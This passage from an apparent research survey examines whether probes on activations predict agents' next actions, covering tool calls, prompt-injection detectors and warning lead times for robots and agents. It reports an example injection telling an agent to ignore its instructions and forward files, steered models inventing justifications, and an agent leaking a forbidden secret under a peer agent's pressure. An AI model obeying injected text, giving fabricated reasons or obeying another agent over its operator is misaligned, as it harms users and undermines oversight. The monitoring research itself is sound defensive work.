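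Longer training generally made the transformer easier to steer towards a chosen subgoal, but beyond 100,000 training steps, probe accuracy fell near the output layer, though not throughout the network. Steering worked best near the middle of the network, while probes could still read the subgoal in later layers. As with π0.5, the best layer for reading may therefore differ from the best layer for intervening.

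The labels also describe the recorded expert's subgoal rather than one the transformer chose, so the probe measures how well the transformer has inferred what another agent is doing. The steering experiments are the evidence that the same network can pursue these subgoals when it controls the movements.

### Other cars and the planned path

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied three driving models in simulation. One imitated recorded drivers, one learned by reinforcement learning, and the third, SMART, predicted the movements of many vehicles at once. Linear probes predicted which cell a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later, on an 8 × 8 grid around the model's own car. Each cell was 12.5 metres wide, enough to cover several lanes.

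Probes on the models' activity predicted other vehicles' positions better than probes on the raw input. For the imitation model, the advantage was larger for cars driving straight than for cars turning.

To test whether these predictions affect the planned path, Jeon and colleagues edited each model's activity for another vehicle in an early layer by adding the probe's vector for a different future position. They then used a second probe to read the model's plan for its own car from a later layer. The edit put the other vehicle in the car's way in some scenes and corrected a mistaken prediction in others. The decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 scenes for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model and 40 of 64 for SMART.

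This links two internal signals, but it doesn't show that the car would have steered differently, because the measured outcome was the decoded plan. The main results also don't include random edits for comparison. This comparison matters because in the Sokoban experiments, random vectors often produced the intended change too.

Jeon and colleagues also examined the moments before simulated collisions. For the imitation model, the probe's signal for nearby vehicles rose clearly only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern in far fewer cases. These episodes all ended in collisions, so they can't show how early the signal appears when the model brakes in time, but they are the ones where a warning would be most valuable.

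### When two goals coincide in training

Subgoals are easier to probe in these settings than they would be for a robot in an ordinary kitchen. The probe has only five labels to choose from for each Sokoban square, 64 squares on a chessboard and four subgoals in the gridworld. Labeled data is also plentiful, with more than 100,000 recorded steps for the Sokoban probes alone. Most test episodes come from the same source as the training episodes, so a high score is weak evidence that a probe would work in unfamiliar situations.

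Bush and colleagues show some Sokoban levels unlike those in training. When a new wall blocked a route, the decoded plan changed to go around it. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five cases shown. These are selected examples, so they don't measure the probe's accuracy on such levels.

Testing a probe on familiar levels can also hide a mistake about what it is reading. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. The maze network's training left it similarly unclear whether the network was heading for the cheese or the top-right corner.

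Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the original CoinRun levels to predict whether the agent is about to reach the coin. In these levels, the agent is also about to reach the end of the level whenever it is about to reach the coin. The probe could use activity related to either, and it would be equally accurate on new levels of the same kind. It could also beat the shuffled-label and untrained-network controls, because the agent did learn the signal. These checks therefore can't show whether the signal represents the coin or the end of the level.

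Suppose the coin is halfway along in 100 test levels, and the agent runs past it to the end in 80 of them. If the probe had learned a signal for the end of the level, it would correctly indicate where the agent was going in those 80, but the researcher would report that the agent was heading for the coin. If the probe had learned to respond to the coin, its prediction would be wrong as the agent approached the coin and ran past. The researcher can distinguish these cases only by using levels that separate the coin from the end.

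Labels that describe behaviour directly, such as "the agent will push a box left from this square", avoid part of the problem because they don't assume a goal, as "the agent is going for the coin" does. In CoinRun, a researcher could label the place the agent reaches and include levels with the coin moved from its usual place in both the probe's training and test data. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the agents much less likely to ignore it. A probe would need such levels too, because otherwise its training data wouldn't distinguish going for the coin from going to the coin's usual place.

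## Can a language-model agent's next action be read from its activations?

A language-model agent acts by writing text. To search the web or issue a refund, it writes a tool call, which names a program and gives its inputs, and the surrounding software runs that program. The target of the agent's next action can therefore be a tool, a move in a game, or whichever of two conflicting instructions in its input it goes on to obey.

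Many of these agents write out their reasoning before they act, so the two natural points to read their activations are the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, and the end of the reasoning, just before the action. The later reading is usually more accurate, but by then the agent has often written down what it is about to do. The earlier reading would be more useful, provided it is more accurate than a prediction from the prompt alone.

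### Whether the model will call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained logistic-regression probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. They used two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks. In When2Call, the right response to a request may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. From the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), they took simple requests that a tool could meet and requests that none of the available tools could. They labelled each example by whether the model called a tool, regardless of whether it should have.

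Before the first reasoning token, probe AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early probe agreed with the probe at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases. In the remaining cases, either the model's choice changed during the reasoning or the early probe was wrong.

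The main results don't include a comparison with a classifier that reads only the prompt. This matters most for BFCL, where the prompt shows whether any tool fits the request, so a careful reader could often predict the outcome. As in *Why2Speak*, prompts with easily guessed outcomes may account for much of the early probe's success.

To test whether the signal affects the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a steering vector

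v = μ(tool) − μ(no tool)

where each μ is the average activity at the end of the prompt over examples with that outcome. Adding a multiple of v should make a call more likely, and subtracting it should make one less likely. The table shows how often the strongest edit changed the decision in 100 new examples per direction.

| Model | Benchmark | Call → no call | No call → call |
|---|---|---|---|
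| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the decision, so the direction of v matters. But the researchers kept adding v while the model wrote its reasoning. The experiment shows that this direction can influence the decision, but it doesn't show that the state before reasoning determines it.

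The reasoning often changed to support the steered action. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same mismatch but concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100, and called the tool. Two other language models classified how the responses had changed, and agreed on 58 of the 62 When2Call examples in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those 58, the reasoning justified the call with invented facts, input values or user wishes. In the other 5, it dismissed an obstacle it had just acknowledged.

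Written reasoning can therefore justify a decision that an outside edit caused. The reasoning may still shape the decision when nobody interferes, but a monitor shouldn't treat plausible reasoning as independent confirmation of why the agent is acting.

### Whether the model needs a tool

A probe can also predict accurately whether a task needs a tool but poorly whether the model will call one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of arithmetic, factual and step-by-step tasks, ranging from ones that most models can do unaided to ones that are almost impossible without a tool. They first had each model answer without tools, and labelled a task as needing one if the model failed.

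Linear probes at the end of the prompt predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. Some of this performance must come from obvious differences in difficulty between tasks, such as multiplying two 12-digit numbers versus adding 20 and 20. But the AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96 within each of the three difficulty levels, so the probes did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones.

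The models' behaviour was much less discriminating. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool caused the opposite problem in Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote that it would call tools but hardly ever produced a valid call. Its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The probe's AUROC for this model was 0.93. As a predictor of the next action, the probe would often have indicated no call on easy tasks where the models made one, and a call on hard tasks where Llama-3.1-8B made none.

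Sun, Liu and colleagues used the probe to choose the opening sentence of the model's response, which said either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% on average and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. The probe's output is useful, but it changed the model's behaviour through the added sentence, so the result doesn't show that the model normally uses the activity that the probe reads.

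### Which tool the model will call

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used an even simpler readout. For each tool, they averaged the activity at the end of the prompt over two or three example requests. For a new request, they selected the tool whose average was most similar to the activity for that request.

Here too, the label was the tool the request called for, not the one the model chose. A separate text encoder that saw only the request identified the right tool about as well as the readout did. On a harder set with ten similar tools, the readout was right 43% to 77% of the time, depending on the model, while the text encoder was right 75% of the time. In a small test of five models on 20 airline tasks, replacing the model's choice with the readout's changed the success rate by −30 to +5 percentage points, depending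 on the model. The readout seems to reflect the topic of the request at least as much as the model's choice.

There is better evidence that this activity affects the choice. Adding the difference between two tools' average activations made the model call the second tool in 56% to 78% of 210 ordered pairs, across eight models. Without the edit, the models named the second tool in at most 1% of pairs, and adding random vectors switched the choice in at most three pairs.

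In the last layer, such an edit may mainly make the first word of the tool's name more likely. An edit that did only this could not switch a model from "get_weather" to "get_news", because both names begin with the same token. Wu and colleagues therefore removed the part of the edit that directly favoured the tools' names. This eliminated almost all of the effect in the last layer but left most of it in the middle layers, so part of the choice happens before the model prepares the name.

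The same averages partly predict wrong choices. Models were more likely to call the wrong tool when a request was almost equally similar to two tools, and the size of this difference in similarity predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models. The models' probabilities for the full tool names predicted errors about as well but took longer to compute. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so these figures are imprecise.

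### Moves on a grid

When an agent is far from its goal, its activations might reveal more than its next step. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text drawing of a grid with walls, and it had to reach a goal square by choosing one move at a time.

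The researchers trained small transformers on the agent's activations from just before or just after its reasoning to predict the next ten moves it made. Each transformer predicted all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its guess for one move to work out the next. A prediction of N moves counted as correct only if all N were right, so random guessing among four directions would succeed 25% of the time for one move and about 0.1% of the time for five.

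The best of these readouts predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time when taken after reasoning and 41.5% when taken before it. The readout after reasoning was also more accurate for sequences of up to four moves. From five moves on, the readout before reasoning was more accurate, but it was right only 7.3% of the time for five moves, 5.0% for six and 3.8% for seven. These rates are still far above chance.

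A second set of probes suggests why the order reverses. They recovered the contents of each square with 75% accuracy before reasoning but only 60% after it, and they became worse at finding the agent and the goal. Arghal and colleagues interpret this to mean that the early activity holds a rough map, and that reasoning shifts the emphasis to the next move. If the goal is four squares to the right and three up, a map showing the agent and the goal indicates the general route but not whether the first step will be right or up. Once the model has settled on "up", that word may dominate the activity while the goal's position fades, which makes the first move easier to read and the fifth harder. The agent can work this way because it has to output only one move at a time.

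Neither reading is an impressive forecast of the next move. After reasoning, the model's probability for its chosen move is close to 1, so its output predicts the move far more reliably than the probe does. Before reasoning, a route-finding program is a fairer baseline than random guessing. In the most maze-like grids, which have only one route to the goal, such a program would have predicted 66.6% of the agent's moves.

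The decoded maps may be more useful for anticipating mistakes. On average, 58% of the agent's poor moves on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Chance could explain part of this, because two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid.

In preliminary tests, activation patching changed the agent's moves only when the researchers patched all layers at once, either at the tokens showing the grid or at the token just before the move. Patching one layer at a time at the tokens where the probes worked had no effect.

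### A final answer or just the next word?

A model that reasons in writing often names several options before choosing one. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. A probe that finds the name at that point may be detecting the next word rather than a decision.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used artificial logic puzzles to separate the option a model mentions next from its final answer. They kept only puzzles that the model went on to answer correctly, and took its activations at the token just before it first mentioned a wrong option, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes on these activations, one to predict the next option mentioned and one to predict the final answer.

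| Model | Next mention | Guessing | Final answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The activations strongly indicated what the model was about to write, but hardly anything about its final answer until the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy in predicting the final answer was 18.2% sixteen tokens before it appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. Without the second probe, this rise would have looked like a decision forming.

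In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues also swapped activity between two points in the same piece of reasoning, each just before the model mentioned a different option. The next option mentioned changed to match the inserted activity in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the activity came from a random point. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, about the same as with no edit.

The pattern did not hold when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Probes read the model's final answer with accuracy 63 percentage points above baseline, compared with 23 points for the next option it mentioned. Accuracy for the final answer was already 40 points above baseline before the reasoning had referred to any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%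 of the time, so it was tracking the model's choice. The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and types of probe. An attempt to vary these separately failed because some probes didn't train properly, so nobody yet knows which difference matters.

For tool calls, this objection applies most strongly to readings late in the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues' probe is almost perfect at the end of the reasoning, but it may only be detecting the call that the model is about to write. The objection is weaker for their reading before the first reasoning token, since several hundred tokens usually separate it from the call. In Wu and colleagues' main experiments, the model writes the tool's name immediately after the reading, so the name is both the decision and the next word.

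### Links between calls and the need for memory

Agents often use the result of one tool call in a later one, for example looking up a customer's ID and then using it to find an order. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a probe to detect such links in Qwen3-32B as it handled simulated customer-service requests. They counted two calls as linked if text from the first call's output reappeared in the second's inputs.

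Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, studied two other needs an agent may have in long tasks, to compress its history to save space and to recall something it removed earlier. A language model labelled the points where each was necessary, and probes predicted these labels from the agent's activations just before its next action. The table compares both groups' probes with predictors that had no access to activations.

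| Property | Probe, AUROC | Predictor without activations | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call uses another's output | 0.869 | Position in the sequence | 0.792 |
| One call uses another's output | 0.869 | Position, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| History needs compressing | 0.831 | Context length, turn count and tool type | 0.758 |
| Agent needs earlier information | 0.765 | Context length, turn count and tool type | 0.549 |

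For links between calls, the text alone accounts for most of the probe's success, and the activations add only 0.039. They add more for indirect links, where information passes through at least one other call. The probe scored 0.986 on these links, compared with 0.823 for position alone. On a benchmark where the model planned all its calls at once, the order of the calls was so informative that the activations added nothing.

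The gap for recall looks much larger, but the baseline is easier to beat because length, turn count and tool type don't show what the agent is working on. Someone reading the conversation could notice a reference to a missing document.

Neither probe predicts the next action directly. Sun and Kazakov read the activations at the end of both calls, when the agent has already written the second one. When they patched the activations to alter the apparent links, the agent's next call never changed. Wang and colleagues' labels, like those for tool necessity, record what the agent needs, which may differ from what it does.

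### Which instruction will the agent obey?

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email telling it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the user's files. The agent's next target then depends on whether it follows the hidden instruction or its original ones.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that attention in some heads moves from the original instruction to the injected one during an attack. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. To choose the heads, they had GPT-4 generate 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a simple attack added. They kept the heads for which

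μ(normal) − 4σ(normal) > μ(attack) + 4σ(attack)

where μ is the average attention on the original instruction and σ its standard deviation. For example, a head that averages 0.60 on normal text and 0.10 under attack, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.02, passes because 0.40 is greater than 0.18. The *focus score* is the average attention that the chosen heads give to the original instruction. If it falls below a threshold, the system rejects the input.

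Hung and colleagues reported that heads chosen in this way work across datasets and types of attack without further training. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this on agents that read emails and tool outputs. They also tried a replacement, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one a weight. A head gets more weight when its focus differs more between attacks and normal text, and less when its focus varies a lot within either group. The table gives the average AUROC over five models. "Synthetic" means the researchers used the simple generated sentences to choose or weight the heads, and "matched" means they used other examples from the same dataset.

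| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, matched | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single messages) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool output) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (multi-step tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker worked well on single messages but was close to chance on AgentDojo, where the attacks are inside long, structured tool outputs. In Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of attacks and harmless inputs from AgentDojo largely overlapped, so no threshold could have separated them well, even one chosen using AgentDojo itself.

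The direction of the change also differed. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads paid *more* attention to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo input contained an attack. Attention Tracker discards these heads because it relies on a drop in focus. AttnDA can use them, which helps explain its 0.94 on AgentDojo, but it needed AgentDojo examples in training. When trained on any of the other datasets, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo sample contained only 51 cases, so these figures are rough, but the gap between 0.62 and 0.94 is probably too large to be due to chance.

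Some instructions in a tool's output are harmless. A grammar checker may tell a writing assistant to use the active voice, which is what the user wants. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a classifier to distinguish between instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and text with no instructions. The classifier uses attention from every token of the tool's output to every token of the user's request, in all layers and heads.

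On new agents from the same eight fields, such as coding and shopping, AlignSentinel missed at most 1% of conflicting instructions and raised false alarms on at most 1% of other inputs. Attention Tracker missed between 1% and 49% of the same attacks in tool outputs, depending on the field. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, so they may share a style that makes the task easier. On IHEval, a benchmark by other researchers, AlignSentinel again made almost no errors on tool outputs, but it missed 4% to 16% of cases where a user's message broke a system rule.

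All three detectors are scored on whether they detect an injected or conflicting instruction in the input, not whether they predict the agent's next action. Suppose 100 emails contain an injection and the agent obeys the injection in 20 of them. A detector that flags all 100 is perfect by this measure, but if each flag is treated as a prediction that the agent will obey, 80 of the predictions are wrong.

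Hung and colleagues found that the types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction, which is some evidence that attention is related to obedience. However, this compares types of attack, not individual attempts, and the wording of the stronger attacks may itself attract more attention. A direct test would use only inputs that contain an injection and check whether the focus score distinguishes the injections the agent obeyed from those it ignored.

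## How long before the act does a warning signal appear?

Probes on language models were usually more accurate just before an action than several steps earlier, but a warning has to leave time to respond. *Lead time* is the time from when a readout first crosses its alarm threshold to the act it warns about. An alarm that sounds 2 seconds before a gripper closes on the wrong object has a lead time of 2 seconds, and one that sounds after the gripper has closed has a negative lead time.

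### Measuring lead time

To measure lead time, a researcher marks when the act happened in each episode, then sets the threshold so that the readout raises a false alarm in a fixed share of harmless episodes, say 5%. The false-alarm rate has to stay fixed because a readout with a low enough threshold will give early warnings in every episode. The researcher then counts how many of the acts the readout had detected by 5 seconds before, 2 seconds before, and so on.

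Suppose two readouts each catch 80 of 100 wrong grasps and raise false alarms in 5% of harmless episodes. They would get the same score over whole episodes, even if one had already caught 70 two seconds before the grasp and the other only 10.

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict from a robot policy's last-layer activations whether an episode would fail. On simulated tasks outside its training data, the network had an average AUROC of 0.78. But this figure uses the network's highest score at any point in the episode, which may come after the mistake. In several of the paper's examples, the alarm came after the robot had missed a grasp, dropped an object or frozen.

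Episode length can also make a detector look better than it is. Successful episodes end when the robot finishes, while failed ones often run until a time limit. A score that only rose with time would therefore tend to end higher in the failed ones.

Scoring individual moments avoids some of these problems, but a high score doesn't guarantee a usable warning. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a probe to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure. They scored it on how well it picked out the last 15, or about 0.75 seconds at the simulator's usual 20 steps per second. In failed episodes with part of the camera image blacked out, its AUROC was 0.97. With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of its scores in unaltered scenes, the probe gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings per episode in those scenes. Some of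 these may have been right, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 unaltered episodes, but an operator would still face several warnings in a typical run. The AUROC fell to 0.69 when the researchers shifted the image instead of covering part of it. Even the 0.97 may be too high, because the training and test episodes began from the same starting positions.

### An agent under pressure to reveal a secret

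The clearest measurements of how a signal grows before the act come from a language-model experiment in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026). An agent had to read a configuration file and write a short status report. The file contained a secret, such as a credential for installing software, and the operator's rule forbade copying it anywhere else. A peer agent asked for the secret over a shared channel for up to 20 rounds. In one episode, the first agent refused four rounds in a row, then posted the secret when the peer called the request a standard handoff between agents.

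In each round, the agent makes one or more model calls, each ending in a message or a tool call. A call counts as a leak if its output contains the exact secret. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, 66 of 152 development episodes and 38 of 89 test episodes ended in a leak. The agent never leaked when the peer asked only about the ordinary task.

The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the prompt, so it scores each call before the model writes anything. Leaks were more common in early rounds, so a probe could have scored well from the round number alone. To prevent this, Raghav compared leaking calls only with other calls from the same scenario and round. The table shows how well probes answered four questions on the development episodes, each time in a scenario excluded from their training data.

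| Question | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Will the agent leak at some point in this episode? | 0.53 |
| Will it leak in this round or the next? | 0.67 |
| Will the next call leak? | 0.75 |
| Will this call leak? | 0.96 |

The probe identified the leaking call very well but was poor at predicting which episodes would end in a leak. On the test episodes, which were new runs of familiar scenarios, its AUROC was 0.98 for a leak in the current call and 0.68 for a leak in this round or the next, though the second figure used a slightly different definition of a leak. The early signal may be weak because the outcome was still open, and no readout can reliably predict a choice the agent has yet to make. When Raghav reran episodes from the same point, they often ended differently.

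A simple text classifier trained on the same labelled calls did almost as well as the probe. It read only the latest message, with the secret masked, and scored 0.96 on the test episodes. The probe scored 0.98, a difference that could be due to chance. A text monitor, which was a commercial model answering yes-or-no questions about a transcript without training on the labelled calls, scored only 0.75. Most of the probe's advantage over the monitor therefore came from training on labelled examples, and access to the activations added little. Even a rule that flagged a call whenever the agent had just read the protected file scored 0.83 on the development episodes.

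Raghav set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in development episodes without pressure. On the test episodes, it then caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent resisted the peer throughout. The untrained monitor caught 10 of the 38 leaking calls and flagged 4.8% of calls in the resisted episodes. Although the probe flagged only a small share of calls in the resisted episodes, 59% of those episodes had at least one flag.

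A second model, gpt-oss-20b, writes private reasoning before it acts, and a probe on this reasoning had an AUROC of 0.91. The probe caught 14 of 26 leaking test calls. In most of those 14, its first alarm came at the first token of the reasoning, so the signal was already there when the call began.

The probe also flags disclosures that the rule allows. In further episodes with Qwen3-32B, Raghav changed the rule to permit sharing. The table shows how many disclosures crossed the alarm threshold when the peer asked for the secret straight away.

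| Disclosure | Agent had just read the secret | Agent had not just read it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 45 of 46 | 19 of 31 |
| Permitted | 35 of 36 | 24 of 73 |

The probe therefore mostly detects that a disclosure is coming, and only partly that it would break a rule. That is the right thing to detect for predicting the next action, but an operator who wanted to stop only forbidden disclosures would need another check.

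### Robots that are about to fail

Most research on early warning in robots tries to predict whether a task will fail. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested how much detectors' success depends on late alarms. They used the AI model Gemini to mark when each mistake became apparent in videos of robot episodes. They counted only alarms at or before that moment, and averaged the share of failures caught over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40% of successful episodes. A detector that fired equally often in successes and failures would score at most 20% on this measure.

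On unseen tasks, a version of SAFE that remembers earlier steps scored between 25% and 51% in six settings, and Podolinsky and colleagues' detector, VLA-TuG, scored between 26% and 48%. VLA-TuG learns only from activations before the mistake, so that it doesn't learn what a robot looks like afterward. This seemed to help most when the new tasks required a skill missing from the training data, where VLA-TuG scored 39% and SAFE 30%. But on a real arm, both scored close to 25%.

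Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoided the need for examples of failure. They trained a linear probe on successful demonstrations to estimate from π0.5's activations how much of a task was left. The alarm score at time t is

s(t) = p(t) − (1 − t/μ)

where p(t) is the probe's estimate of the share left and μ is the average length of a successful episode. If successes take 20 seconds on average and the probe estimates after 10 seconds that 80% of the task is left, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The robot seems to be behind schedule.

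The researchers tested the probe on 600 simulated episodes, half of them failures. The table shows the share of failures that each monitor had caught by different points in the episode, with false alarms in 5% of successful episodes. Robometer is a separate vision-language model that judges progress from video and, for this test, received extra training on the same tasks.

| Monitor | 25% of episode | 50% | 75% | End |
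|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

SAFE without memory caught the most failures by the end of the episode but the fewest by halfway, which a score for the whole episode would have hidden. On average, the progress probe's alarms came 60% of the way through. These figures don't give a lead time because the table measures time from the start of the episode, not from the mistake. An alarm at 60% could come before or after the robot drops something.

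The progress score also depends on elapsed time. In the example above, the expected share left after 30 seconds is −50%, so the score is 0.5 even if the probe estimates that the task is complete. Some of the late detections may therefore show only that the episode has gone on too long. Comparing the probe with a fixed-time alarm would show how much the activations add, but Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report this comparison. On a real robot arm, the probe separated failed moments from successful ones with an average AUROC of 0.78 across six tasks. The AUROC was 0.87 for stacking blocks but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where a spill can be random and hard to see.

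*VLA-Scope* (2026) measures every episode at the same point, so differences in episode length don't affect the result. After 60 actions, in a task that allowed up to 220, it detected 70.7% of failures and raised false alarms in 12.5% of successes. In some of the detected failures, the robot may already have made its mistake by then. In one missed failure, the early movements looked normal, but the robot hardly moved from about action 68 onwards.

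### Warnings before the point of no return

A robot that misses a grasp can often try again, so a warning can still be useful after the mistake. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured lead time against a *point of no return*, where the policy's estimated chance of success falls to 10% or less and stays there. They estimated this chance by saving states from simulated OpenVLA episodes and restarting the policy from each one. The table shows how early their predictor gave warning at three alarm thresholds. The lead times cover only the failures caught before the point of no return, and the conversion to seconds assumes 20 steps per second.

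| Threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures caught in time | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps (9.5 seconds) |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps (8 seconds) |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps (3.5 seconds) |

At the strictest threshold, the predictor caught only a third of failures in time, but half of those warnings came at least 3.5 seconds before the point of no return. The longest lead times came with false alarms in nearly two thirds of successful episodes.

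Before the point of no return, the predictor's AUROC was 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.79. Some of this early success may also come from identifying the task. OpenVLA put a book in a caddy in 80% of episodes but put two moka pots on a stove in only 12%, so a predictor that identified the moka pots could predict failure before the arm moved. The predictor also used image tokens from the network's first layer, where little processing has happened, so much of what it learned could have come from the picture itself.

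### Attention heads that track a route

Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, looked for warning signs in NaVILA, a policy that guides a robot through a building from written directions. They searched its 1,024 attention heads for ones whose attention moved along the directions as the robot advanced and whose focus changed when it left the route, and kept the best three.

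Their alarm uses the entropy of these heads' attention, which is low when a head concentrates on a few words and high when it spreads over many. At each step, they divide the current entropy by its average over the previous ten steps:

R(t) = E(t) ÷ average of E(t − 1) to E(t − 10)

Jeong and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as a sign that the robot has lost its place in the directions. The alarm sounds when R has been above 0.95 for nine steps in a row. Since this threshold is below 1, the alarm can sound even when entropy is flat or has fallen by less than 5%.

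The attention-based alarm caught 44.6% of the episodes in which the robot left the route and gave false alarms in 11.7% of normal episodes. In a second test set, made up of unseen environments, it caught 41.9% and gave false alarms in 9.6%. A simple rule that flags a robot when it stops making progress caught 24.5% in the first set and 29.6% in the second, with about half as many false alarms. The attention-based alarm caught more deviations, but it is hard to say how much better it was because the false-alarm rates differed.

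Waiting for nine steps reduces false alarms but delays the warning. When a robot started on the route and then left it, it typically took six or seven steps on the route and nine or ten off it. If the count began when the robot left the route, the alarm would sound near the end of the recorded deviation. It could sound sooner only if the count began while the robot was still on course. NaVILA makes about 0.3 decisions per second on the robot, so nine steps take roughly half a minute. The alarm mostly detects a deviation that is already under way, and a separate controller then drives the robot back to its last safe position.

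### Predicting failure and predicting the target

As with the early-attention result for KNOWS, an alarm that predicts task failure does not necessarily identify what the agent will pursue. A robot told to pick up a mug may fail by taking the bowl or by dropping the mug. Conversely, a readout of the next target could correctly identify the mug without predicting that the robot will drop it.

VLA-TuG goes a little further than most detectors by sorting failures into ten kinds, and it does so more accurately than always guessing the most common kind. One kind, acting on the wrong object, made up 37% of failures in the largest set of simulated tasks. But this warning indicates only that the arm is going for something other than the instructed object. In a scene with five other objects, an operator still wouldn't know which one to protect.

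Raghav's probe comes closer to predicting a target because its label is a specific act, disclosing a particular secret. A similar robot experiment would use conflict tests and measure whether the readout identifies the object 2 seconds, 1 second and half a second before the gripper closes. None of these robot studies reports such measurements.

### How much time does an intervention need?

A warning is early enough if

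lead time > time to read the signal + time to decide + time to act

Reading the signal takes almost no time. Podolinsky and colleagues' probe needs 0.12 milliseconds, although new activations arrive only about every 0.4 seconds, as with KNOWS. Deciding and acting take longer, and how much longer depends mainly on whether the agent can safely wait.

| Agent | When the warning comes | What a response needs |
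|---|---|---|
| Language model with a secret | Before the leaking call writes anything | The software must hold the output until a check is complete |
| Robot arm (Rogers and colleagues, strictest threshold) | Median of 3.5 seconds before the point of no return, for a third of failures | Up to 0.4 seconds for a new reading if the policy plans eight steps at once, plus time to stop |
| Navigating robot | Often about half a minute after it leaves the route | Time to drive back |
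| Simulated car that imitates drivers | Clear only in the last second before a collision | Time to brake or swerve |

The language model has the shortest warning in the table but may be the easiest agent to stop. Its message has no effect until the surrounding software delivers it, so even a last-moment warning is early enough if the software waits. A person could take ten minutes to review the message, though this would delay the agent's work.

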